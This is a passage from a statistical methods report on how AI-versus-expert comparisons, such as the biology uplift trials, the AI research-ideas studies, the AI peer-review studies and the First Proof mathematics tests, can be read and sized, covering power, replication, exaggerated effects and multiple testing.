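Only ten of the 57 took the written and multiple-choice tests. Each alternated between working with and without models, like the readers in radiology studies. A laboratory trial can't easily do this, because people who have learned a technique with a model's help still know it when they work without one. Even if the gain on the VCT had varied between the ten people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for the average gain would run from about 8 to 37 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be luck, although the researchers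 alternated the conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one.

The paper describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to over 17%. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

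On many of the tests, the models alone did better than the novices using them. Novices evidently fail to benefit from some of the information a model can provide when they have to ask for it and judge the answers, and they may lose more of that benefit in laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The two studies are compatible because large gains in answering questions could produce small gains in physical work, but the laboratory trial was too imprecise to show how small.

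### Newer models

Both studies tested models from around mid-2025, so their results don't measure how much a model from late 2026 would help. METR notes that four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. One of them, GPT-5, reached the participants about two weeks before the end. The newest models in the trial were six months old when the results came out in February 2026, and two months later GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the VCT. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Newer models probably help beginners more, but we can't tell how much more from a test score.

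METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests to check the models released in between. Each trial could then show how much a given rise in test scores changes what people can do in a laboratory.

A repeat at the same size would detect a large change. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% takes only about 50 people per group. But when Parry and colleagues asked about a repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would succeed. If the rate without models were 5%, detecting that difference would take about 2,200 people per group.

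## Research ideas: replication lessons from an advantage that did not last

In the biology studies, models that beat experts on written questions gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. Similarly, a research idea that reads well may fail when someone tries it. In 2024, a Stanford University team found that expert reviewers rated AI-written ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In 2025, after other researchers had carried out some of the ideas, the team found that this advantage had disappeared.

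### Rating the proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing. Each had ten days to write one proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as reducing bias or improving mathematical answers. Each researcher earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas.

A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one proposal on the same topic for each human proposal. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. Si also picked a second set of 49 from the system's ideas by hand, 17 of which were also in the first set. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones.

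Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring ideas from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. Human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, and the system's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64.

Each idea had two to four reviews and each reviewer wrote two to seven, so the reviews were not independent. Si and colleagues therefore analysed the scores in three ways. One analysis treated every review as a separate observation. Another averaged the reviews of each idea, which allows for good ideas getting several good reviews. The last took the reviewers who had scored both kinds of idea and subtracted each one's average for human ideas from their average for AI ideas, so that a lenient reviewer's leniency cancelled out. The table gives AI's lead in points, with an asterisk where it was significant after the researchers' correction:

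| Unit of analysis | Novelty, system's picks | Novelty, Si's picks | Overall, system's picks | Overall, Si's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 0.80* | 0.97* | 0.17 | 0.66* |
| Idea | 0.76* | 0.92* | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Reviewer | 0.94* | 0.86* | 0.24 | 0.66* |

The novelty result holds in every row. Averaging by idea or by reviewer doesn't account for both kinds of repetition at once, but a mixed-effects model can, and Si and colleagues report that such models supported their conclusions. The AI's lead in overall quality is much less certain and appears mainly when a person chose among its ideas. The researchers acknowledged that their study was too small to reach firm conclusions on measures other than novelty.

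The correction for multiple tests was also a little lenient. The published p-value of 0.03 for the novelty of the system's own picks, averaged by idea, matches a Bonferroni correction for five measures. But the study compared two sets of AI ideas with the human ones on each measure, which makes ten tests. Correcting for all ten would raise that p-value to about 0.056, above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the result for Si's picks would easily remain significant.

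The human writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared people's typical ideas with the best of thousands from the system. That comparison is fair for someone who wants a good idea from either source, but it doesn't show that the system would beat a researcher's best idea.

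### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each turned one of these proposals into a finished project. They chose topics they knew, and the organisers randomly assigned them a human or an AI idea within those topics without telling them its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. The results received 181 reviews from 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from.

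| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on all four measures. Human ideas barely changed, except for a 0.6-point drop in the overall score. In this paired comparison of each idea with itself, the drop was significantly larger for AI ideas on every measure.

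It is less clear whether the human ideas were now better. When the researchers treated each review as independent, human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. When they averaged the reviews of each idea, no difference was significant. Averaging is the right approach because reviewers of the same project tend to agree. For effectiveness, treating reviews as independent would give a standard error of about 0.3 points, but the p-value from the averaged analysis implies about 0.5. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval for the human lead runs from −0.4 to 1.7, and the minimum detectable difference is about 1.4 points, more than AI's lead before execution. With 19 human and 24 AI projects, the study could show that AI's advantage had shrunk but not which kind of idea produced better research.

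AI's larger drop most likely occurred because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work. Several of them wrote that an AI idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that reviewers of the proposals had overlooked. Six AI proposals had called for human evaluation, for example by native speakers of various languages, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

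Some of the drop was probably regression to the mean. The AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness and the human ones 4.8, a lead of 1.2 points. In the full 2024 study, both AI sets had averaged about 5.5 and the human ideas 5.1, a lead of roughly 0.4. Each idea's rating was based on only two to four reviews, which makes it noisy. In 2024, the scores from one half of an idea's reviewers correctly predicted whether the other half would place it near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. New reviewers would probably have given AI a lead smaller than 1.2 points even if nobody had run an experiment. But regression to the mean can't explain the novelty scores, because AI's novelty lead was about as large in the subset as in the full study.

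Dropouts are another possible source of error. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. Only one left because the idea was too vague, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them really left because their project was going badly, the finished projects would be better than a random selection, and the comparison would favour whichever side had lost more bad ideas.

### A failed replication or a better measure?

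A replication repeats a study to see whether the result holds. Replicating the 2024 study would mean using the same questions with new proposals, or at least with new reviewers for the old ones. If AI's novelty lead disappeared, the 2024 result would look like a fluke.

The 2025 study kept the old ratings of the proposals and measured a different outcome, the quality of the finished research. So the 2024 finding may still be true of how experts rate proposals. The follow-up undermines the inference that a highly rated proposal will lead to good research, and a 2024 study with ten times as many reviewers would have had the same weakness. Asking the 58 new reviewers to score the original proposals as well would have separated the effect of the experiments from the effect of changing the reviewers.

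Both results also concern one model from mid-2024. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better when tested, but higher ratings for their proposals would not be enough to show this.

### What happened when psychologists repeated their studies

True replications have often failed to reproduce the original results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported on repeats of 100 published psychology studies. 97% of the originals had found a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the average effect was about half as large. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, because the repeat also has sampling error and may differ in some detail that matters. But chance alone would not halve the average effect, so the originals must have overestimated the effects on average, or the repeats must have weakened them somehow.

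Low power is one reason to suspect exaggeration. Button and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the median power of neuroscience studies was about 21%. Power that low makes even significant results less trustworthy. Suppose one in five effects that researchers look for is real. Out of 1,000 studies with 20% power and a 5% significance threshold, 40 would detect a real effect and 40 would be false alarms, so half of the significant results would be wrong. With 80% power, 160 would detect a real effect and 40 would still be false alarms.

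Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found low power in research on language models as well. On three of the benchmarks they examined, the average claimed improvement was smaller than the minimum detectable difference. On MRPC, which tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points and the minimum detectable difference was 1.62.

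Studies that relied on human ratings were no better. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons based on human ratings from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, and 69% of them used 100 items or fewer. In simulations with typical variation between raters, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is 1.8 points, more than twice the novelty lead that Si and colleagues found. For a third of the comparisons, the papers did not report how many ratings each item had.

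### A lead of 2 points measured with an error of 4

Suppose a model's true lead over people is 2 points and the study's standard error is 4, which is between the paired and unpaired values in the 200-question example at the start of the report. A significant lead has to be at least 1.96 × 4, or 7.8 points. The probability of getting one is

$$P\!\left(Z > \frac{7.84-2}{4}\right) = P(Z > 1.46) \approx 7\%,$$

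where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The chance of a significant result in the wrong direction is another 0.7%, so the power is about 8%.

Every significant lead in the model's favour must then overstate the truth almost fourfold, and on average it overstates it nearly fivefold. About one significant result in 11 says that people are better. Gelman and Carlin named these two problems in 2014. An exaggerated size is a Type M error, for magnitude, and a wrong direction is a Type S error, for sign. Both become rarer or milder as the study gets more precise:

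| Standard error | Power for a true lead of 2 | Smallest significant lead | Average significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 17% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 52% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The exaggeration comes from selection. If 100 teams ran the study with a standard error of 4 and all published, their average lead would be close to 2 points. If only those that found a significant lead for the model published, readers would see about seven studies with an average lead of 9.6 points, and a larger replication would then look like a failure.

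The 2024 ideas study had a milder version of this problem. In the analysis by idea, the system's picks needed a novelty lead of about 0.7 points to be significant after the correction, and the observed lead was 0.76. A lead that close to the minimum is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, even without considering what happens when people carry out the ideas.

### Choices that researchers can make after seeing the data

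A study can also produce false findings when researchers have several reasonable ways to analyse it. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated researchers who could choose between two outcomes, add participants if the first result was not significant, adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions. With all four choices available, the simulated researchers found a "significant" effect in 61% of experiments where none existed. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn also ran a real experiment and used such choices to produce the false finding that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people about a year and a half younger.

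Researchers have even more freedom when they compare people with models, because they pay for the human answers once but can rerun the model cheaply. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each one's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 3 points above their true average. Trying ten prompts is sensible if the researchers then test the winner on new questions. If they compare its original score with the human baseline instead, they add those 3 points to the model's lead. The same thing happens when researchers test each new version of a model against the same human scores and people hear only about the version that won.

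Researchers also choose how to score the results. Si and colleagues had five measures, and a headline claim about overall quality would have been much weaker than one about novelty. A grader can give credit for partly correct answers or require complete ones, and can accept the model's first answer or the most common of several. Three prompts, two model versions and two scoring rules make 12 comparisons, each with its own chance of a Type I error.

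Researchers also have to decide which participants to exclude. Leaving out people who rushed or gave up raises the human baseline, but either excluding or keeping them can be reasonable if the researchers set the rule beforehand. Preregistration, which the persuasion researchers used, limits these choices. It helps less with unpublished losses, unless readers can look up the registered studies that were never published.

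### Reviews of other people's papers

In October 2026, the Harvard researchers Gary King and Steven Worthington announced an advantage for AI in a related task, criticising research papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Ten manuscripts had two human reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web search.

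The main judge was another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which compared each pair of reviews in both orders. A review won only if the judge preferred it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors then judged ten pairs each and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

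The human baseline was much stronger than in the ideas study. Specialists in each field chose the reviewers, who had to write at least a page and a half and could expect more paid work if they did well. In a survey, 65 of the 74 authors who responded rated the quality of the human review as high or very high.

King and Worthington cite two other studies from 2026 that disagree. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 BMJ Open articles. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues studied 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, and two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

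| | Papers | Human reviewers | How the reviews were compared | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajakumar and colleagues | 119 | Journal referees | Detail and variety of points | People |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40 | Journal referees (77 reviews) | Ratings by two editors | AI, on 5 of 7 criteria |
| King and Worthington | 124 | Paid experts (134 reviews) | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI |

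The two journal studies may not conflict, because a review can contain fewer distinct points and still seem more useful to an editor. They also tested different models. Low human effort probably doesn't explain the BMJ Open result, since the paid experts presumably worked harder than ordinary referees and still lost. The cardiology study is the hardest to generalise from. The same two editors scored all seven criteria, so a shared preference for one style of writing could have decided several of the five that made up the majority.

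### How far a large effect protects a study

King and Worthington's effect is very large, which is the obvious reply to all these worries. If the editors had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 4 would occur about once in 17,000 studies. The result would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for 800 tests, so trying a few prompts or scoring rules could not have produced it. Exaggeration is also a smaller concern, because if editors really preferred AI reviews only 60% of the time, they would choose them 26 or more times out of 30 in about one study in 660.

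This reply is right about luck and flexible analysis. The researchers also say they wrote the custom prompt before any judging and never adjusted it to the judges' scores. A replication with similar papers and the same judges would almost certainly favour AI again.

In principle, all 134 main comparisons could reflect a single bias in GPT-5.5 as a judge, such as favoring long lists of suggestions, and adding manuscripts would only reproduce it. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds a win rate near 100% suspicious and notes that a language model also produced the categories on which the reviews were compared. A biased judge can make a result more extreme, so a large lead doesn't rule out bias. King and Worthington tested for some obvious biases. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that AI kept its advantage among reviews of similar length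 and when the human reviews were rewritten in an AI style.

The editors are a useful check, but there were only three of them, so the 95% interval for the average editor depends heavily on how their 26 choices of the AI review were split. The interval would start at 49% if they chose it 10, 9 and 7 times, but at 72% if they chose it 9, 9 and 8 times. Their agreement with GPT-5.5 is also less informative than it seems, because a judge that always picked the AI review would have agreed with them in 26 of 30 cases too. A confident but mistaken criticism could have impressed the editors, because they had not read the manuscripts and, as Erz adds, may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects.

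An audit of the reviews' claims reduces this last worry. EconoTimes reports that the auditors found 57 incorrect assessments out of 1,039 (5.5%) in the AI reviews written without web search, and 152 out of 956 (15.9%) in the human reviews. Claims in the same review aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than these totals. But even if every review had been either entirely right or entirely wrong, the interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 18 percentage points. The AI reviews seem to have been more accurate, though a reviewer can also make few mistakes by sticking to safe remarks.

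King and Worthington say they did not measure whether the AI reviews lead to better papers. Their judges read reviews much as the 2024 reviewers read proposals, and the 2024 ratings did not predict the outcome. Reviews may be easier to judge by reading than untested ideas, since a reader who knows the manuscript can check most criticisms immediately. Still, a direct test would randomly assign authors an AI or a human review and have experts score the revised papers without knowing which kind each author received. If those scores varied as much as the effectiveness scores in the 2025 ideas study, 124 papers would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 points out of ten.

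## How many questions and how many people a safety claim needs

Researchers can calculate before a study starts the smallest difference it will be able to detect. In the last example, 124 papers would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 points. The same calculation shows how large a comparison of people and models must be to support a safety decision. A comparison that can detect differences of a few points must be larger than most of those described so far.

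### The number of questions

In a paired comparison of right-or-wrong answers, each question gives a difference of +1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the person is right, and 0 otherwise. Let $d$ be the share of discordant items and $\delta$ the model's true lead. The squared difference is 1 on discordant items and 0 on the rest, so it averages $d$, and the variance of the difference is $d - \delta^2$. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the lead is

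$$SE = \sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}.$$

An observed lead is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Observed leads scatter around the true one, and 80% of them come out higher than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true lead therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting $\delta = 2.8 \times SE$ and solving for $n$ gives the sample size, which in general form is

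$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2},$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power.

| True lead | Questions if $d$ = 0.12 | Questions if $d$ = 0.24 | Questions if $d$ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 140 | 290 | 480 |
| 5 points | 370 | 750 | 1,250 |
| 3 points | 1,040 | 2,090 | 3,480 |
| 2 points | 2,350 | 4,700 | 7,840 |

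The 200-question example at the start of the report had 48 discordant items, so its $d$ was 0.24. Detecting an 8-point lead with 80% power would have required about 290 questions.

Researchers can estimate $d$ from a small pilot study. If they can only guess the two scores, say 70% and 62%, they can cautiously assume that whether the model answers a question correctly is unrelated to whether the person does. That makes $d$ about 0.45 and raises the number of questions needed to detect an 8-point lead from 290 to about 550.

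In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan drop the small $\delta^2$ term and solve the formula for the minimum detectable difference, which is at most $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$. For 200 questions and a $d$ of 0.24, this bound is 9.7 points. They propose that benchmark designers commit to a minimum detectable difference before running any model.

A study is too small if the expected lead would only just be significant. Half of such studies would observe a smaller lead and miss it, so their power is 50%. Reaching 80% power takes about twice as many questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions (p = 0.049), but a test designed to detect a gap of that size would have needed about 20,000.

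Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives only half the required sample size. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, and their answers have a correlation of 0.3. A calculator for unpaired comparisons might give 736 questions, which researchers might then multiply by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the pairing, giving 515. The correct number is 1,028, because the 736 includes the variance of only one model's score, while a difference between two scores contains the variance of both. The factor of two was already known, and Kotawala doesn't claim that published studies have made this error.

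The mistake in this shortcut may also be harder to make than the paper suggests. A calculator for two independent groups should return about 1,470 per group, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the right answer. Kotawala lists R's pwr package among the tools that return 736, but the package's function for comparing two proportions uses the two-group formula. It is still worth checking which number a calculator reports.

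### Questions from the same source

The table assumes independent questions. If they come in groups of $m$, the required number grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, the design effect, where $\rho$ now measures how similar the differences are within a group. With groups of ten and a $\rho$ of 0.1, a 5-point lead requires about 1,420 questions instead of 750.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on a test that generates school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score across random draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so the extra variants add little information.

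Qiu also found that results from earlier systems can predict the effect for a new one. On a set of software repair tasks, ten earlier submissions predicted the typical increase in standard deviation to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two software projects. But differences between people and models may cluster more strongly than the scores of similar AI systems, so a pilot with people would be a safer guide.

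Kotawala gives an extreme case from MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two models with neighbouring ranks were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, about 430 would have been enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mainly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raises the requirement to about 13,600 questions, more than the test contains. That correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, so it would be too strict for a claim about those 14 alone.

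### The number of people

If skill varies between people with a standard deviation of $s$ points, testing $D$ people leaves a standard error of $s/\sqrt{D}$ even with unlimited questions. The number of people needed is then at least

$$D \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 10 points, a little more than the 8 assumed for doctors, detecting a 5-point lead takes at least 32 people, or about 34 if the standard deviation must be estimated from the same people. Detecting a 3-point lead takes at least 88 people, and a 2-point lead almost 200.

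When the number of questions is limited, a study needs more people. The next table uses the same total variation between questions as the 200-question example. As in the medical section, it assumes that half of this variation comes from the questions themselves and half from particular people doing unusually well or badly on particular questions.

| People, each answering every question | Questions needed to detect a 5-point lead |
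|---|---|
| 30 | No number is enough |
| 35 | 3,600 |
| 40 | 1,720 |
| 50 | 990 |
| 100 | 530 |
| Unlimited | 360 |

Few experts would answer 530 questions, but a study can divide the questions among them. If 100 people each answer 60 questions from a set of 600, and every question goes to ten people, the study still has 80% power and needs 6,000 human answers instead of 53,000.

Some safety tests have no right answers and rely on people to judge, for example, whether a reply is harmful, so the number of raters matters too. The Decoder's article *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology in which the usual three to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons. More than ten were generally necessary to capture the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings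 in total were often enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters. For a score based only on the majority verdict, it was better to use more items with fewer raters each.

Studies of which model people prefer have similar problems. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that inconclusive results often reflected low power rather than equally good models. Choosing prompts carefully cut the variance between prompts by a factor of 1.5.

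### When to run the model again

Running the model several times is usually the cheapest way to gain precision, but the gain has a limit. Miller's planning formula splits the variance of a paired difference into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from randomness in each side's answers. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the model's share of the randomness. With Miller's illustrative variances, and one answer per question from a person, the number of questions needed to detect a 5-point lead is:

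| Model runs per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 920 |
| Unlimited | 870 |

The first few extra runs are therefore worth having, but they help little if the model nearly always gets the same questions right or if most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a few people.

Evaluators can also remove the randomness by making the model always give its most likely answer. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and may not improve precision. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. Averaging many runs removes two thirds of the variance that its score would have with a single random run. Forcing the most likely answer removes none of it, because the model then always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong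 if its chance was below.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write, and then twice revise, the software through which they played unfamiliar puzzle games. Ten evaluations of one unchanged version on the same 20 games gave scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

Lehmann and Vahdati also report the power of their main comparison, which few studies do. Across 27 independently built programs, two revisions raised the average score by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. They state that 27 programs give 80% power only for an average change of about 6.5 points, so readers can see that a useful gain remains possible.

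### Ten problems in research mathematics

Collecting hundreds of questions is difficult when each one takes an expert weeks to create and other experts days to grade. Tests of whether AI can do research, including research on AI itself, have this problem. For example, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), from a project run by mathematicians, tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not published. The systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 specialists met at Harvard to grade them.

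*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the number as "six or seven". If the ten problems were a random sample of such problems, six successes would give a 95% interval from about 26% to 88% for the share the system could solve. One of its four failures was due to a technical fault that left it with no answer to submit.

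The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on so few problems. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues reject it for small tests because the bell curve is a poor approximation with so little data, and because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, which can be badly wrong. In their simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

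First Proof (2026) reported in October that, in its third batch, all the solutions from a system built on the Chinese model Kimi K3 had major errors. A score of 0 out of 10 makes the estimated standard error zero, so the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the system were certain to fail on every other problem too.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval includes every true success rate $p$ for which the observed score $\hat p$ would not be surprising:

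$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

Unlike the usual formula, Wilson's method calculates the standard error from the rate under consideration instead of the observed score. The other method, which is Bayesian, starts by treating all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the results. It gives nearly the same intervals as Wilson's. A third option, the "exact" interval, contains the true rate at least as often as its confidence level requires, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice. The interval from 26% to 88% is an exact interval.

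| Problems solved | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 100% |

For paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the correlation between the two sides' answers. Their main simulations somewhat favour Bayesian methods because the true scores are drawn from the same uniform distribution that those methods assume. But in simulations that broke this assumption, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual formula. Bowyer and colleagues give no minimum number of questions for using the usual formula, because it depends on the test.

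None of these methods makes ten problems very informative. In the third batch, the ETH team's system solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. First Proof says each solved two more than in the previous batch. For the ETH system, a rise from seven to nine on two different sets of ten problems has a p-value of about 0.6, and even a rise from six to nine would have a p-value of 0.3. AI probably did improve between June and October, but the evidence must come mainly from other sources.

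A small set of problems can be enough to detect a large difference. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and the Kimi K3 system solved none, so all seven discordant items (those only one system solved) favoured Astra. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.016. With ten problems, a side that loses no discordant items must win at least six to reach significance, and a side that loses one must win at least eight.

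First Proof would need about 92 problems to narrow the interval around a 60% success rate to 10 percentage points on either side. At its current rate of three specialists per problem, it would need about 276 specialists.

### A baseline of 100% by construction

No human took the test behind Castelvecchi's headline that humans outperformed AI. Every problem came from mathematicians who had already solved it, so the human score was ten out of ten by construction. Some mathematicians had needed days and others months, while the AI systems had 24 hours for all ten problems. The organisers had also tried the problems on several AI models beforehand, and none had solved any of the final ten. The test can estimate how many problems of this kind an AI system solves, but to compare that with human ability, the organisers would have to give the problems to mathematicians who had not seen them.

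METR has people attempt the tasks it gives to models. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Those long tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models. If a model succeeds on about half of the 31, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 33% to 67%.

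The human data is thinner. METR's HCAST collection, which supplies most of the tasks, originally came with 563 human attempts at 189 tasks, or about three per task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR estimated some of the human times instead of measuring them. METR also generally cut off attempts at eight hours and averaged only the successful ones. If half of the people need six hours for a task and the other half need 12, an eight-hour limit gives a recorded time of six hours instead of nine. This bias makes models look weaker, because a model that solves the task gets credit for a shorter one.

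Because few tasks are hard enough for the newest models, estimates of their abilities also depend on the choice of analysis. METR (2026) wrote in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

Epoch AI, another organisation that tests models, held a competition in 2025 in which about 40 mathematicians and students worked in eight teams on 23 hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22% of them. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The Wilson interval for o4-mini runs from about 10% to 42%, which includes both human figures. The competition therefore could not show whether the model was better than a typical team or worse than all the teams combined.

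### Ten areas at once

Safety decisions often depend on several abilities, such as virology, hacking and AI research. Claiming that a model is better than experts in at least one of these areas is very different from claiming that it is better in all of them.

A model that only equals the experts in all ten areas has a 40% chance of appearing better in at least one, if the tests are independent and each uses the 5% threshold. A Bonferroni correction fixes this by lowering the threshold for each area to 0.5%. Keeping 80% power in each area then takes nearly twice as many questions.

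A claim that the model is better in all ten areas needs no correction for multiple tests. If the claim is false, the model is not better in at least one area, and that area's test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that it is. But the combined test has low power. If the model is better in every area and each test has 80% power, all ten tests will detect this only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time. Raising this to 80% requires about 98% power in each area, which takes a little over twice as many questions. These figures again assume that the tests are independent. If the tests tend to succeed or fail together, the 11% would be higher.

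Testing many areas also makes safety claims harder to support. To show that a model is still weaker than experts in all ten areas, evaluators have to succeed in all ten tests, so they will often fail to show it even when the model is harmless.

### One release after another

Developers release new models every few months and test each one. Ten independent tests of successive releases carry the same 40% risk of at least one false alarm as tests of ten areas. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results several times. They limit the total chance of a false verdict and divide this error budget among the checks.

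A developer planning ten releases could allow each test an error rate of 0.5%. A developer that doesn't know how many releases it will make could halve the allowed error rate each time, starting with 2.5% for the first release and 1.25% for the second. The total never exceeds 5%, but by the tenth release the allowed error rate is about 0.005%, and the test needs 3.6 times as many questions as a single test at 5%.

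Other methods set a threshold that stays valid however often someone checks the results, which would have suited the poker scores, since they were checked early. Using such a threshold roughly doubled the number of questions needed in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro.

Limiting false alarms protects developers from unnecessary precautions. False all-clears matter more for safety and need their own limit. If ten successive models are all just capable enough to be dangerous, and each independent test has a 5% chance of missing this, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one model is about 40%.

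When the same human baseline is reused, any error in it affects every comparison. If 20 experts represent a profession in which skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard error of 2.2 points. If they happened to be 4 points better than the profession as a whole, every new model would look 4 points weaker relative to experts than it really was, and testing more models against the same baseline would not reveal the error.

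### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A safety rule also has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. One option is to take precautions only after a study shows that the model is better than experts. Another is to take them unless a study shows that the model still trails experts by more than a margin, such as 5 points.

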